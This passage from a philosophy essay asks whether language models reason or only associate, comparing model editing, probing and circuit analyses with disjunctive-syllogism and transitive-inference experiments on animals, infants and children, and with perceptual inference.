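Model editing, which Gottlieb and colleagues set aside for lack of space, provides some evidence on this. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes how Meng and colleagues altered one layer of a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. A belief that combined with other beliefs would lead to this advice, but a link between two names would not obviously do so. But the prompt "Rome has a tower called" did not produce "the Eiffel Tower". This counts against a robust belief, though it is also odd for an association, since associations usually work in both directions.

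### Why chatting is not supposed to count

The remaining way to change what a model does is to talk to it. If a model says that Baltimore is the capital of Texas, a user can point out that Baltimore is not in Texas, and the model may withdraw its answer. Models also pick up patterns from a prompt. Given that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, a model will match 4 with 9. Gottlieb and colleagues grant that this looks like learning and doesn't look much like association. They nevertheless deny that it shows a model responding to reasons. Their main argument runs as follows:

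1. To change a model by reasons, what the user says must become the model's own reason for changing.
2. Nothing can be a thinker's own reason unless the thinker believes it.
3. A model's beliefs lie in its weights.
4. A conversation does not change the weights.
5. So nothing a user says in a conversation can be the model's own reason.

The first step relies on a distinction between a reason that counts in favour of something and a reason that moves someone. Vegetables are healthy, which is a reason to eat them, but a boy may eat them only to please his parents. Philosophers disagree about whether reasons of the second kind are beliefs, propositions or facts. Gottlieb and colleagues argue that the dispute makes no difference here, because on each view the thinker must at least believe the relevant proposition before acting on it.

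They also consider a less demanding idea, that a user's remark might change the model rationally by directing its attention. In a transformer, attention is the mechanism that determines how much each earlier part of the text affects the processing of a later part. But people's attention isn't always open to rational criticism. For example, nobody is unreasonable for turning towards a gunshot. According to the philosopher Susanna Siegel, attention is open to it only when a conclusion controls it, as when an employer skims past certain CVs because of something he has inferred from a prejudice. To know whether a model's attention was of this kind, we would already have to know whether the model makes inferences.

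### Beliefs that last as long as a conversation

The third step of this argument is the weakest. Gottlieb and colleagues cite Chalmers for it, but on his account only dispositional beliefs, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France, would be encoded in the weights. Occurrent attitudes, which are active at a particular time, would be encoded in the network's activations, the temporary values its units compute while it processes a text. Judging now that France has won more medals than Australia is an occurrent attitude. A user's remark changes a model's activations, so it could produce a judgement without changing any weights.

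Gottlieb and colleagues count judgements as thoughts alongside standing beliefs, so they can hardly object that such judgements are too fleeting to matter. People with severe amnesia also reason from what they have just heard, although they will not remember it ten minutes later. If you tell one of them that the shop is closed on Mondays and that today is Monday, they can conclude that the shop is closed, and what you told them is their reason.

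Researchers have found states of roughly the right sort in activations by using probes, small programs trained to read some piece of information from a network's activity. Chalmers describes one that recovers whether a key is in a chest from the activations of a model that has read a short text. Another recovers who lives in which country by detecting which name the model has bound to which place. Researchers also read the positions of the pieces from a network trained on the board game Othello. When they altered the activity that encoded a black piece on a certain square so that it encoded a white one, the network chose moves that suited the altered board. The network was therefore using the information, though it was small and trained only on Othello.

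Such a state might still not be a belief. When a model reads a novel, its activations may encode that a key is in a chest even though the model does not take this to be true. Chalmers therefore argues that we need to know what attitude a system has to a proposition as well as which proposition it represents. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes a method on which an internal state is a belief if it does what beliefs characteristically do, and not what desires or intentions do. This test allows for temporary beliefs, but the paper argues that researchers have not yet applied it successfully, even in the standard cases.

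Other theories of belief don't require a particular internal state. On dispositionalist theories, to believe something is to be disposed to act and speak in certain ways. On interpretationist theories, it is roughly to behave in a way that makes sense if one believes it. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that all viable theories of these kinds, narrowly understood, imply that language agents, programs that use a language model to pursue goals, have beliefs. It also mentions the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's view that a being with only some of the usual dispositions is a borderline believer. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that describing highly capable models as having beliefs predicts their behaviour well, though this was not true of early models.

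If beliefs are patterns of behaviour, they can change while the weights stay fixed. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7 per cent after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety questions. Grok 4's shifted by 27.2 per cent on political issues after it read texts from the opposing side. Reasons may not have produced these shifts, since a model might simply drift towards whatever it has been reading. But the shifts make it hard to deny that a conversation can change a model's beliefs in some ordinary sense.

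One might object that a conversation does not change the model, so the new beliefs cannot belong to it. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users talk to virtual entities bound to the memory of particular conversations. He attributes "quasi-beliefs" to them, a term that leaves open whether they have genuine minds. Such an entity could acquire a quasi-belief from what a user says even though the underlying model stays the same. Keeling and Street (2026) discuss Jonathan Birch's opposing view that there is no persisting subject to have the beliefs, because several models may take part in producing one character in one conversation.

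The second step is also doubtful. Smithies notes that we can believe the sky is blue because it looks blue, so a reason can be a perceptual experience rather than a belief. People also reason from suppositions, as when a mathematician supposes that there is a largest prime number in order to derive a contradiction. A prompt might likewise give a model something to reason from, whether or not the model believes it.

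Gottlieb and colleagues have another reply. They find it "a bit forced" to speak of changing a model during a conversation, since the model was already disposed to give one answer before the correction and another after it. But something similar is true of people. When you learned about the banana prank, you did not change your rules of inference. You gave up the premise that bananas are yellow, and you were already disposed to stop drawing the conclusion if that happened. Your new opinion will probably last longer than a chatbot's, but the test was whether reasons make a difference, even a brief one. The news about the poison fails to make even a brief difference to the smell of lutefisk.

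### Telling reasons from prompts

None of this proves that models infer, because a word in a prompt can also bring up another word by association. We therefore need to know how a model responds when reasons and associations favor different answers.

*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) reports how firmly nine models hold a prediction, depending on the form in which they received the evidence. For an ideal reasoner, only the amount of evidence should matter, but for the models the form and the question mattered a great deal too. When the prompt stated a rate, the models held on to it as if it were worth 54 observations when tested with one question, but no amount of further evidence moved them when tested with another. An ideal reasoner would treat the two questions alike. When the models first wrote down the counts, however, 64 observations were worth between 58 and 67, whatever their form.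 The answer followed the written count even when the count was wrong, as one would expect of someone who reasons from a false premise.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum give an example that distinguishes the two explanations more clearly. You are absorbed in a book when the door of your flat opens and shuts. It is usually your nosy landlord, because your roommate spends most of her time elsewhere. But you know that the landlord is abroad, and a moment later you find yourself believing that your roommate is home. If the sound only set off associations, it should have made you think of the landlord, and recalling his trip should have strengthened that thought. Instead, recalling his trip led you to think of your roommate.

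A language model that reads the same story and names the roommate has passed a small version of this test. But it might have done so without using a general rule, having learned from many similar stories that "abroad" makes a person less likely to appear. To rule this out, one would have to vary the people, places and reasons for absence, and find that the answer always depended on the same structure: one of two possibilities holds, the first does not, so the second does.

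## The dog at the crossroads: inference in animals, infants and simple machines

The landlord is abroad, so it must be the roommate at the door. Chrysippus, a Stoic logician of the third century BC, told of a dog that seems to reason in the same way. It is chasing a rabbit and comes to a place where three roads lead on. It sniffs at the first road and finds no scent, sniffs at the second and finds none, and then runs down the third without sniffing. If the dog is reasoning, its inference is:

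1. The rabbit took road A, road B or road C.
2. It did not take A.
3. It did not take B.
4. So it took C.

Logicians call this pattern a disjunctive syllogism. Its shortest form is "A or B; not A; so B". In *Logic for Dogs*, Andrew Aberdein describes a debate at Cambridge in 1615, before King James, in which John Preston argued that dogs use logic. A hound has the first premise in its mind, Preston said, and "smells out the minor with his nose". Chrysippus himself eventually decided that the dog was doing something simpler, according to Engelmann, Haux and colleagues (2022), in *Do chimpanzees reason logically?*

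The dog could be doing at least two simpler things. It might avoid any road without a scent and take whatever is left, with no opinion about where that road leads. Or it might treat each road as a place where the rabbit could be, and cross off A and B. It would then run down C because the rabbit might be there, without concluding that it must be. Only a dog that reasons from the premise that the rabbit took A, B or C should become surer of C each time another road turns out to be wrong.

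In 2001, John Watson and colleagues looked for this growing confidence. An experimenter carried a toy behind three screens and came out empty-handed, but had secretly not left it behind any of them. After finding nothing behind two screens, children aged four to six hurried to the last one, while dogs slowed down, as animals do when a search goes unrewarded. *The emergence of reasoning by the disjunctive syllogism in early childhood* (Mody and Carey, 2016) takes this as a sign that the children drew the inference and the dogs did not.

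### Two cups and four cups

In 2004 Josep Call gave apes a simpler task. An experimenter hides food in one of two cups behind a barrier, then shows that one cup is empty. Chimpanzees choose the other cup almost every time. Some individuals of many other species also pass, including monkeys, lemurs, ravens and dogs. When Mody and Carey gave 24 toddlers aged 23 months a version with buckets and a ball, they went to the correct bucket on 78.5 per cent of trials.

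Apes seem to do more than avoid the empty cup, though that would be enough to pass. In one variant, the experimenter hides an apple in one cup and a banana in the other while the ape watches, then secretly removes one fruit and shows it to the ape. The ape never sees an empty cup, yet some apes reliably choose the one that still has fruit in it. They must have kept track of which fruit was in which cup. But they could still be ruling out one cup without becoming any surer that the other contains fruit.

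Mody and Carey designed a task in which that difference would affect the choice. They hid one sticker in cup A or cup B, and another in cup C or cup D. Then they showed the child that A was empty. A child who reasons "A or B; not A; so B" knows that B has a sticker, while C and D remain uncertain. A child who has only crossed off A has three cups that might contain a sticker, and should choose B a third of the time. Training trials used only three cups. The child saw one sticker go into a single cup and another into one of a pair, so the child could identify the cup sure to hold a sticker without ruling out another.

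| Age | Chose the certain cup in training | Chose cup B in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 2½ | 47% | 36% |
| 3 | 60% | 58% |
| 4 | 71% | 64% |
| 5 | 72% | 76% |

Each age group had 24 children. The youngest almost never chose the empty cup, but they chose among the others at random. So a child can pass the two-cup task without making the inference, and an animal might too. The youngest children may have lacked the concept "or", a word children rarely say before age three. They may also have had trouble keeping track of four cups.

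### One guess at a time

Brian Leahy and Susan Carey proposed in 2020 that young children and animals have no concept of possibility. Jones and Call (2025), in *Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task*, explain how this would work. When an experimenter hides food in one of two places, A or B, the animal imagines it in one of them, say A, and takes this guess for fact. If A turns out to be empty, the animal revises its guess and goes to B. It considers only one place at a time and never uses "or", although it looks as if it had weighed two alternatives.

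Suppose one piece of food is certainly in cup A and another is in B or C. On this explanation, the animal guesses that the second piece is in B and then thinks it knows where both pieces are, so it should choose A only half the time. Engelmann and colleagues found that 16 chimpanzees chose the certain cup on 51 per cent of such trials. The 2½-year-olds' 47 per cent in the training trials also fits. A child with no notion of certainty would do about that well, even though the result looked like success compared with the one-third expected from random choice.

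On this view, the right baseline for the four-cup test is also a half, because a child who finds A empty changes her guess to B and then chooses between B and her guess for the other pair. According to the published statistics, the margin of error on the three-year-olds' 58 per cent is about 11 points either way, so their score is not clearly above a half, though the five-year-olds' score is. The guessing account also fits the youngest children poorly, because their 36 per cent is below the half it predicts.

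In another version of the task, the experimenter reveals a reward in one cup and takes it away. If the reward was in A, it was not in B, so the child should choose from the other pair. A random choice among the three remaining cups would be right two-thirds of the time. Children do not reliably choose correctly until they are five. Three olive baboons stayed with the right pair after finding an empty cup but were at chance after finding a full one. The chimpanzees showed the opposite pattern, staying on only 48 per cent of trials after an empty cup but switching on 85 per cent after a full one. Engelmann and colleagues conclude that explanations without deduction fit their results best.

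A grey parrot called Griffin did much better. *Logical reasoning by a Grey parrot* (Pepperberg, Gray and colleagues, 2018) reports that he outperformed even five-year-olds with both three and four cups, and that control trials ruled out a learned habit of choosing the cup next to the empty one. Griffin had learned English words for objects, colours and shapes but none for "or" or "not". His exceptional memory for moving objects may explain why he succeeded where apes and small children fail. Until recently he was the only parrot to have passed. Pepperberg and Hartsfield (2025) repeated the study with more birds in *A test of inference by exclusion in grey parrots*. According to an account in Lafeber's *Avian Expert Articles*, three others did at least as well as five-year-olds.

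### Bets on a grape

Chimpanzees sometimes treat their guesses as uncertain. In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong* (Jones and Call, 2024), a chimpanzee first chose between two cups, one of which had a grape under it. The experimenter then offered half a grape in exchange for whatever was under the chosen cup. The chimpanzees accepted on about 11 per cent of trials, on average, when they had seen the grape being hidden, and on about 53 per cent when a barrier had blocked their view. A chimpanzee that took its guess for fact would have had no reason to accept more often when its view was blocked.

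In a later experiment, the chimpanzees saw what was under the cup they had not chosen before deciding whether to take the half grape. They took it about 13 per cent of the time when that cup was empty and about 71 per cent of the time when it held the grape. What they learned about one cup therefore changed what they expected of the other, a link between the alternatives that the two-cup task could not reveal.

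They need not have used deduction. Rescorla (2009), in *Chrysippus' dog as a case study in non-linguistic cognition*, draws on robotics to explain the dog's behaviour by probabilistic reasoning over cognitive maps (internal representations of how places are laid out). Suppose the dog starts by giving each road a probability of one-third, and its nose misses a real trail one time in ten. If it smells nothing on A, the probability of A falls to about 5 per cent, and B and C rise to about 48 per cent each. If it smells nothing on B either, the probabilities of A, B and C are about 8, 8 and 83 per cent, so a third sniff may not be worth the delay. The dog has responded well to its evidence, but nothing in its head needs to have the form "A or B or C".

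Mody and Carey reply that children aged three and over chose the right cup about as often when they had to work it out as when they had seen the sticker go in, which suggests they were certain and not just more confident. But a child who updated probabilities and trusted what she saw would also be certain. If there is a sticker in A or B, and A is empty, the probability that it is in B is 1. She would therefore choose the same cup as a child who reasoned by elimination. Jones and Call accept that their own experiment cannot distinguish between the two procedures.

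Flexibility may be a better guide. Jones and Call gave four-cup tasks to 19 apes of four species. One orangutan did exceptionally well when she made both choices herself, switching pairs on 8 per cent of trials after finding an empty cup and on 90 per cent after finding a full one. She could have been reasoning, or using the rule "if you lose, stay; if you win, switch". To test this, Jones and Call added trials with both pieces of food in the same pair, which reversed the right response. The orangutan made some of the errors that the simple rule would produce, and the apes also did worse on the ordinary trials. They may have been overloaded, since most had coped with a two-cup version, but they did not show that they could apply the inference wherever it was needed.

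In *A Continuity in Logical Development*, Cesana-Arlotti and Halberda (2024) found that 36 children aged 2.3 to 3.2 years ruled out alternatives when learning a new word, learning a fact about a person and finding the winner of a race. In a separate study, *Three-Year-Old Children Can Reason via Disjunctive Syllogism*, 73 three-year-olds chose which of two gumball machines would produce the gumball an experimenter wanted. A strategy that worked only for cups would not help with a new word, so the children probably used a more general method, though it could still be a way of adjusting probabilities.

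### The umbrella and the doll

Researchers cannot ask babies to choose a cup, but babies look longer at events that surprise them. In *Precursors of logical reasoning in preverbal human infants* (2018), Cesana-Arlotti, Martín and colleagues showed infants of 12 and 19 months films in which two objects with identical tops, such as an umbrella and a doll, went behind a screen. A cup scooped up one of them, leaving only the object's top visible. Then the screen came down and revealed the umbrella. The object in the cup had to be the doll, but in half of the films it turned out to be another umbrella. The 19-month-olds looked at the second umbrella for 10.5 seconds on average, compared with 7.7 seconds for the doll. The 12-month-olds looked for 7.6 and 6.2 seconds respectively.

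Another pair of experiments tested whether the infants were just reacting to the same object appearing twice. The umbrella came out from behind the screen and went back, and then either the umbrella or the doll came out. This time the umbrella's return was the consistent ending, and both age groups looked longer at the doll. The infants' pupils also widened more when they could work out what was in the cup than in films where they already knew, and they then looked from the visible object to the cup on 71 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent in the other films.

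These results are good evidence that the infants worked something out before the ending, but they do not show that it involved "or". An infant could guess that the umbrella is in the cup and correct this when the umbrella appears elsewhere. Or she could keep track of two objects and two places, so that once she has matched the umbrella to one place, only the doll is left for the other. Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues answer that checking hypotheses one after another would still require the infant to represent all the alternatives, and that a logical inference is the simpler explanation. This answer works against the proposal that infants rank hypotheses by probability. It is less effective against the proposal that an infant makes a single guess, since she would have no list of alternatives until that guess proved wrong.

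Infants pass the test with films at 12 months, yet children fail the one with four cups at 2½, which is strange. The cups require a choice and strain memory more, so the older children may have the ability but still fail the task. Or the films may require only tracking objects, in which case the two tasks measure different things.

### Five pictures in order

Animals also seem to reason about order. If Ben is taller than Cara and Cara is taller than Dan, Ben is taller than Dan. To test for this kind of reasoning, called transitive inference, experimenters show an animal two pictures at a time and reward it for choosing A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. They then present B and D together for the first time. They use this pair because choosing A was always rewarded and choosing E never was, whereas B and D were each right in one pair and wrong in another. Many species, including monkeys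 and pigeons, choose B.

A very simple program can do the same. It stores one number for each picture, starting at 0, and chooses the picture with the higher number. When it sees a pair X and Y, it expects X to be the rewarded one with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(x − y)),

where *x* and *y* are the stored numbers. If X is rewarded, the program adds 1 − *p* to X's number and subtracts the same amount from Y's, so a surprising result changes the numbers more than an expected one. Chess ratings work in much the same way. If the program makes its changes after each round of the four training pairs, the numbers develop like this:

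| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After round 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| After round 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0 | −0.12 | −0.88 |

In the second round, B loses only 0.38 to A, because A is already expected to win, but gains 0.50 from C. D gains 0.38 from E and loses 0.50 to C. So the program scores B higher than D, although it has never compared them and cannot combine "B beats C" with "C beats D".

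Extra practice with one pair shows how the program differs from a reasoner. One more trial in which D is rewarded over E raises D's number from −0.12 to 0.20, and the program now chooses D over B. A reasoner would not change its mind, because further proof that D comes before E is irrelevant to whether B comes before D. With smaller adjustments, the program would make the same mistake after more repetitions.

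Greg Jensen and colleagues tested monkeys on a similar principle in 2019 by giving bigger rewards for pictures later in the order. A monkey that chose only by the size of past rewards would choose wrongly. The monkeys made more mistakes but eventually learned to choose by order in spite of the rewards, so reward values affected their choices without fully explaining them.

Joining two lists is a harder test. Suppose the program also learns a second list, from F to J, whose numbers come out the same as those for A to E. It then learns that E comes before F. A reasoner can work out that D comes before G, since D is before E, E before F and F before G. The program adjusts only the numbers for E and F, which leaves D at −0.12 and G at 0.12, so it wrongly chooses G. Monkeys that Treichler and Van Tilburg trained in the 1990s handled such combined lists correctly.

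Even this does not require anything like a chain of sentences. In 2015 Jensen and colleagues described a program that places every picture on a line and can move all of them after each trial, including those not shown. It makes transitive choices as monkeys and people do. Nelli and colleagues (2023) modified a neural network's learning rule so that it could quickly join two lists, as their human participants did. Unlike the simpler program, these programs represent the order as a whole. Once B and D have places on a line, their order is already settled, and nothing more needs to be derived. The monkeys may have learned the order this way too.

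### How little an inference needs

Boghossian would not count any of this as inference in his sense, which covers only conscious reasoning. The usual objection is that his taking condition is too demanding for animals and infants, who plausibly have no concept of support. He can reply that he is only stipulating one notion of inference. But he counts Luke's reasoning during hide-and-seek as inference, and a three-year-old who finds cup A empty and goes to cup B seems to be doing much the same thing. If Luke's taking can be tacit, Boghossian needs to explain why the three-year-old's or Griffin's can't be.

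Some animals may even evaluate their evidence. In a 2025 experiment, chimpanzees received one clue about where food was and then a conflicting one. 404 Media's *Chimps are capable of human-like rational thought, breakthrough study finds* explains that a weak clue might be the sound of a shaken box and a strong one a view of the food. Popular Science's *Chimpanzees shock biologists with rational thinking* reports that the chimpanzees kept their first choice when the evidence for it was strong and switched when the new evidence clearly outweighed it. This shows that they were sensitive to the strength of evidence, but it is less clear that they thought about how strong it was, because a simple calculation of probabilities would also give more weight to seeing than to hearing.

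Hilary Kornblith, in *On Reflection* (2012), denies that such thoughts could make someone responsive to reasons. If a belief is justified only once the thinker has reflected on the reasons for it, then the belief reached by reflecting must itself be reflected on, and so on without end. Reflection is also often unreliable. In an experiment by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the one on the far right. When asked why, they cited its quality, and almost none accepted that position had mattered. Kornblith concludes that reflection is just more thinking, with the same weaknesses, and that animals can reason and have knowledge without it.

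The argument works against anyone who thinks a step becomes an inference only when the thinker has stopped to approve it. Boghossian does not require that, but Kornblith's regress resembles the ingress regress, which tacit taking does not obviously stop. Kornblith's own view has the opposite difficulty, because once he drops reflection, he needs some other reason to say that the monkey infers and the five-number program doesn't.

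Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would deny that Rescorla's dog makes an inference, because they hold that bare inferential transitions require sentence-like structure, and a map marked with probabilities has no "or" in it. The same would go for a monkey that reads an order off a line. This seems too strict. The dog's confidence in road C rests on what it smelled on the other two roads, and would change if it picked up a scent on either. In everyday terms, that is drawing a conclusion from evidence. If Rescorla is right, the dog lacks a logical rule, so it could infer without following or being guided by disjunctive syllogism.

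Cameron Buckner sets the minimum lower still. In *Rational Inference: The Lowest Bounds* (2019), he argues that the inferences of creatures without language are basically judgements of similarity, in which an animal groups its present situation with others it knows how to deal with. In one of his examples, a lioness has to judge whether a giraffe is worth attacking, since a grown giraffe can kill a lion with a kick. She might see that it resembles vulnerable prey she has met before, because it limps or has strayed onto bad ground, and attack for that reason without going through any premises. Buckner considers such a judgement rational if it depends on the features that give her a reason to act and those features are in fact associated with success in her surroundings. He adds that animals can sense how good a match is, and so have some control over whether to act on it.

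This account is plausible for the lioness, who has to weigh many features at once, but it fits the four cups less well. All the cups look equally promising, and B stands out only because it was paired with A and A is empty. An animal could learn to recognise situations of this kind as similar, but if it can do so whatever the cups look like and wherever they stand, it is close to having the rule. A programmer could also easily make the five-number program pause when two numbers are nearly equal, which would give it a crude sense of how good its choice is. Buckner can answer that the program has no goals, and so no reasons for its choice to depend on.

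None of these proposals implies that the animals follow a rule in the full sense. A chimpanzee that swaps its cup for half a grape treats its guess about where the grape is as possibly wrong. To follow disjunctive syllogism, it would also have to treat going back to the empty cup as a mistake in its reasoning, and no experiment with cups has tested whether chimpanzees do this.

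## Shape from shading and a logic circuit: inference below the level of the person

In the cup experiments, the whole animal chooses a cup. But psychologists also attribute inferences to parts of an animal, especially the visual system. A grey disc that is brighter at the top than at the bottom looks like a bump. If you turn the page upside down, it looks like a dent. The shading fits either shape, because a bump lit from above and a dent lit from below both have bright tops. People see the disc as if they had assumed that light comes from above, which it usually does, and worked out the shape from that.

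In the 1860s, the German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz described perception as a kind of inference. An astronomer who calculates where a star is from how it looks at different times draws a conscious conclusion, using the laws of optics. Someone who sees how far away a tree is may know no optics, but Helmholtz thought the result was similar enough to call it the product of an unconscious inference. He also noticed that, unlike conscious conclusions, these can't be resisted, so an illusion persists even when we know it is one.

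### Bump or dent

Modern versions of Helmholtz's idea use probabilities. Suppose that light comes from above with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise from below, and that bumps and dents are equally likely whatever the light. There are four possibilities:

| | Light from above (0.9) | Light from below (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Bump (0.5) | Bright top: 0.45 | Bright bottom: 0.05 |
| Dent (0.5) | Bright bottom: 0.45 | Bright top: 0.05 |

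Seeing a bright top leaves only a bump with light from above and a dent with light from below. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a bump is its share of what remains:

P(bump | bright top) = 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9

If only one shape in five were a bump, the same calculation would give 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69.

The visual system might carry out this calculation step by step, with one brain state representing the usual direction of light, another registering the shading, and the two combining to produce a state that represents a bump. If so, it is reasonable to say that the visual system infers the shape. But the brain might instead link bright tops directly to bumps, without representing light at all. It would then merely compute the result that an inference would give. Or the probabilities might exist only in the psychologist's description, as the law of gravitation describes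 a falling stone although the stone doesn't calculate anything. People's reports about discs can't show which of these is right, since the direct link would give the same answer for every disc.

A better experiment changes the supposed assumption and looks for effects elsewhere. In 2004 Wendy Adams, Erich Graf and Marc Ernst let people touch shaded shapes as well as look at them. The shapes people felt were consistent with the shading if the light came from a slightly different direction than they had been assuming. Afterwards they interpreted shading differently, and the change carried over to another task, judging how light an object's surfaces were. If the training had only changed a direct link from bright tops to bumps, it should not have affected the second task. So a single state that works like an assumption about light seems to contribute to both judgements. This supports the strong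 reading, at least for the visual system, though the person looking at the disc may have no opinion about where the light is.

### States that are not quite beliefs

Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, called states that help to produce beliefs but are not themselves beliefs "subdoxastic". One of his examples is an experiment in which Bela Julesz showed a grid of random black and white dots to each of a person's eyes. When the two grids were identical, the picture looked flat. When Julesz moved a patch of dots sideways in one grid, the patch seemed to float in front of the rest or behind it. People could see this but could not say why. Some mechanism in them must have measured the displacement, but they had no beliefs about it.

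Stich thinks two features distinguish such states from beliefs. The first is that we have no conscious access to them. A cooperative adult can tell you whether Paris is in France, but she can't tell you how far a dot on her left retina is from the matching position on her right.

The second mark is isolation. Beliefs are "inferentially promiscuous", in Stich's phrase, because almost any belief can help lead to almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. Suppose Ana believes that if the patch is out of place, the projector is broken. If an engineer tells her that the patch is out of place, she will conclude that the projector is broken. Her visual system had registered the same displacement all along, but this only changed the depth at which she saw the patch. Beliefs also have little influence on the visual system. If you look at the shaded disc with your head upside down, you will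 probably see a dent, although you know which way is up.

Stich admits some cases are less clear. In one experiment, Eckhard Hess showed men two photographs of the same girl, one retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men found her more attractive in that one but could not explain why. Some of them might have noticed the pupils if asked, just as people can recall their mother's maiden name when asked. Stich thinks asking about the maiden name brings out a belief the person already had, while asking about the pupils produces a new one. Before being asked, the men could not have combined the size of the pupils with other things they believed.

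The two marks can also conflict. A post on the Brains blog, also called *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, describes someone who is ready to judge that a certain principle of grammar is true. She also believes that if it is true, Noam Chomsky is mistaken, but she is not disposed to conclude that he is mistaken. Her state is accessible to consciousness but isolated. It is natural to criticise her for failing to draw the conclusion, whereas nobody would criticise Ana for failing to use what her retinas register. This suggests that conscious access matters more than isolation to whether we can hold someone to a standard, while isolation matters more to what a state can do.

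Harman had used perception to argue that there is no important boundary here. He held that people infer what is in front of them from the stimulation of their retinas, and that since only beliefs can enter into inferences, retinal stimulations must be beliefs. Stich accepts that inference may go down to the retina, but he prefers to give up the principle that only beliefs can enter into inferences. He also points out that what matters is whether the visual process resembles the one by which people form new beliefs from old ones, not whether "infer" sounds natural when psychologists apply it to vision. In 1978 he thought nobody understood either process well enough to be sure that they were alike.

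The visual system partly resembles the student. It seems to combine an assumption with evidence, as she combines a conditional with the fact that it rained. But she can withdraw her conclusion or give up a premise when she sees dry streets, whereas the disc keeps looking like a bump whatever anyone learns about it.

### One cause for many steps

Stich's marks tell us when a state falls short of belief, but not when such states embody a rule. Martin Davies proposed a test for this in 1990. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, explains it with an imaginary network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with either "Paris" or "Berlin". On Davies's account, the network has tacit knowledge of where the Eiffel Tower is if it satisfies three constraints:

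- Semantic description: its inputs and outputs stand for something, in this case attractions and cities.
- Causal systematicity: when several of its steps share a pattern of meaning, a common cause inside the network is responsible for all of them. A single mechanism leads from every prompt about the Eiffel Tower to "Paris".
- Syntactic structure: the inputs that belong together share a physical property that engages this mechanism, such as a unit that is active whenever the prompt is about the Eiffel Tower.

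The word "syntactic" has nothing to do with grammar here. Tacit knowledge in this sense requires more than conformity to a rule, but it does not require the rule to be written down in the system. A printed table of prompts and cities satisfies the first constraint but fails the second, because each answer comes from a separate row. Budding points out that researchers can test for a common cause by altering it and seeing which answers change. Budding adds that this gives Davies a reply to Quine, who had asked how we could know which of the many sets of rules that fit a speaker's behaviour actually guides it. Adams, Graf and Ernst ran a similar test on vision, though they altered the common cause by training people rather than by intervening directly in their brains.

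Davies thought the neural networks of his day lacked tacit knowledge because they failed the third constraint. They represented a word as a pattern of activity across many units that varied with the context. "Coffee" had one pattern in "drinking coffee" and a slightly different one in "a cup of coffee". Because no property was common to all the inputs about coffee, nothing could ensure that they engaged the same mechanism. Davies held that it is only approximately true to say such networks know a rule.

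Budding argues that language models can satisfy a weaker version of this constraint. A model's embedding layer turns each token into a list of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. She thinks this similarity can serve in place of an identical property if it leads the network to process similar inputs in the same way. As evidence that it does, she cites experiments in which Meng and colleagues changed where a model located the Eiffel Tower by altering one of its layers. The edited model also gave the new location in response to paraphrases, and its answers about other things mostly stayed the same. We would expect these results if the edit had changed a common cause of the model's answers about the tower's location.

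Budding concedes more than she needs to in one respect. A transformer's embedding layer assigns "coffee" the same numbers wherever it appears, and context changes the representation only in later layers. So all prompts that contain the word share a property at the start. Only paraphrases that use different words require an appeal to close representations, and closeness is a weak condition. The representations of "Paris" and "Berlin" are also close, since both are capitals, but the network must not treat them alike. So only interventions can show whether two inputs engage the same mechanism.

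Budding is careful about how much the interventions have shown so far. The edits sometimes failed to carry over to paraphrases and sometimes changed unrelated answers. Hase and colleagues later found that editing other places in a network worked about as well, so the place where Meng and colleagues located a fact may not be the common cause. The model, GPT-J, was also an early one. These are good reasons to treat her conclusion as a claim about what language models can have. The example is also limited because the location of the Eiffel Tower is a single fact, whereas modus ponens applies to any subject.

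### A circuit for finding the right fact

*A Implies B* (Hong, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024) seems to be the first analysis of how large pretrained models solve problems in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". In one problem, A or B implies C, D implies E, A and D are true, and B is false. The models had to say whether C is true. After seeing a few worked examples, they had to write a short proof beginning with the fact that settles the question, here that A is true. On problems with "or" only, Mistral-7B got about 70 per cent of the proofs right and Gemma-2-9B about 83 per cent. Gemma-2-27B got 86 per cent right on problems with "and" as well.

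Hong and colleagues studied the moment before a model writes its first letter. They focused on attention heads, the parallel parts of a layer's attention mechanism. Each head divides its attention among the earlier positions in its own way.

To find out which heads mattered, they used causal mediation analysis, the kind of intervention that Nikankin and colleagues also made on arithmetic prompts. Here the two prompts differed only in the question. One asked about C, so the proof should begin with A, and the other asked about E, so it should begin with D. A head mattered if giving it its activity from the second prompt moved the model's preference from A towards D. In Gemma-2-9B this picked out four kinds of head:

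| Kind of head | Where a typical one directs its attention | Apparent function |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | Over 85% to the conclusion of the relevant rule | Finds "A or B implies C" |
| Mover | About 50% to the letter in the question | Carries the result to the end of the prompt |
| Fact-processing | About 60% to the sentence with the right fact | Finds "A is true" |
| Decision | About 80% to the right letter | Selects "A" |

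They also tested whether these heads were enough. They let only 13 heads respond to the prompt about C and held all the others at their activity from the prompt about E. This restored 94 per cent of the model's normal preference for A. When they also held the decision heads fixed, the model preferred D at least as strongly as it normally prefers A. Without the fact-processing heads, only 17 per cent of the preference for A remained.

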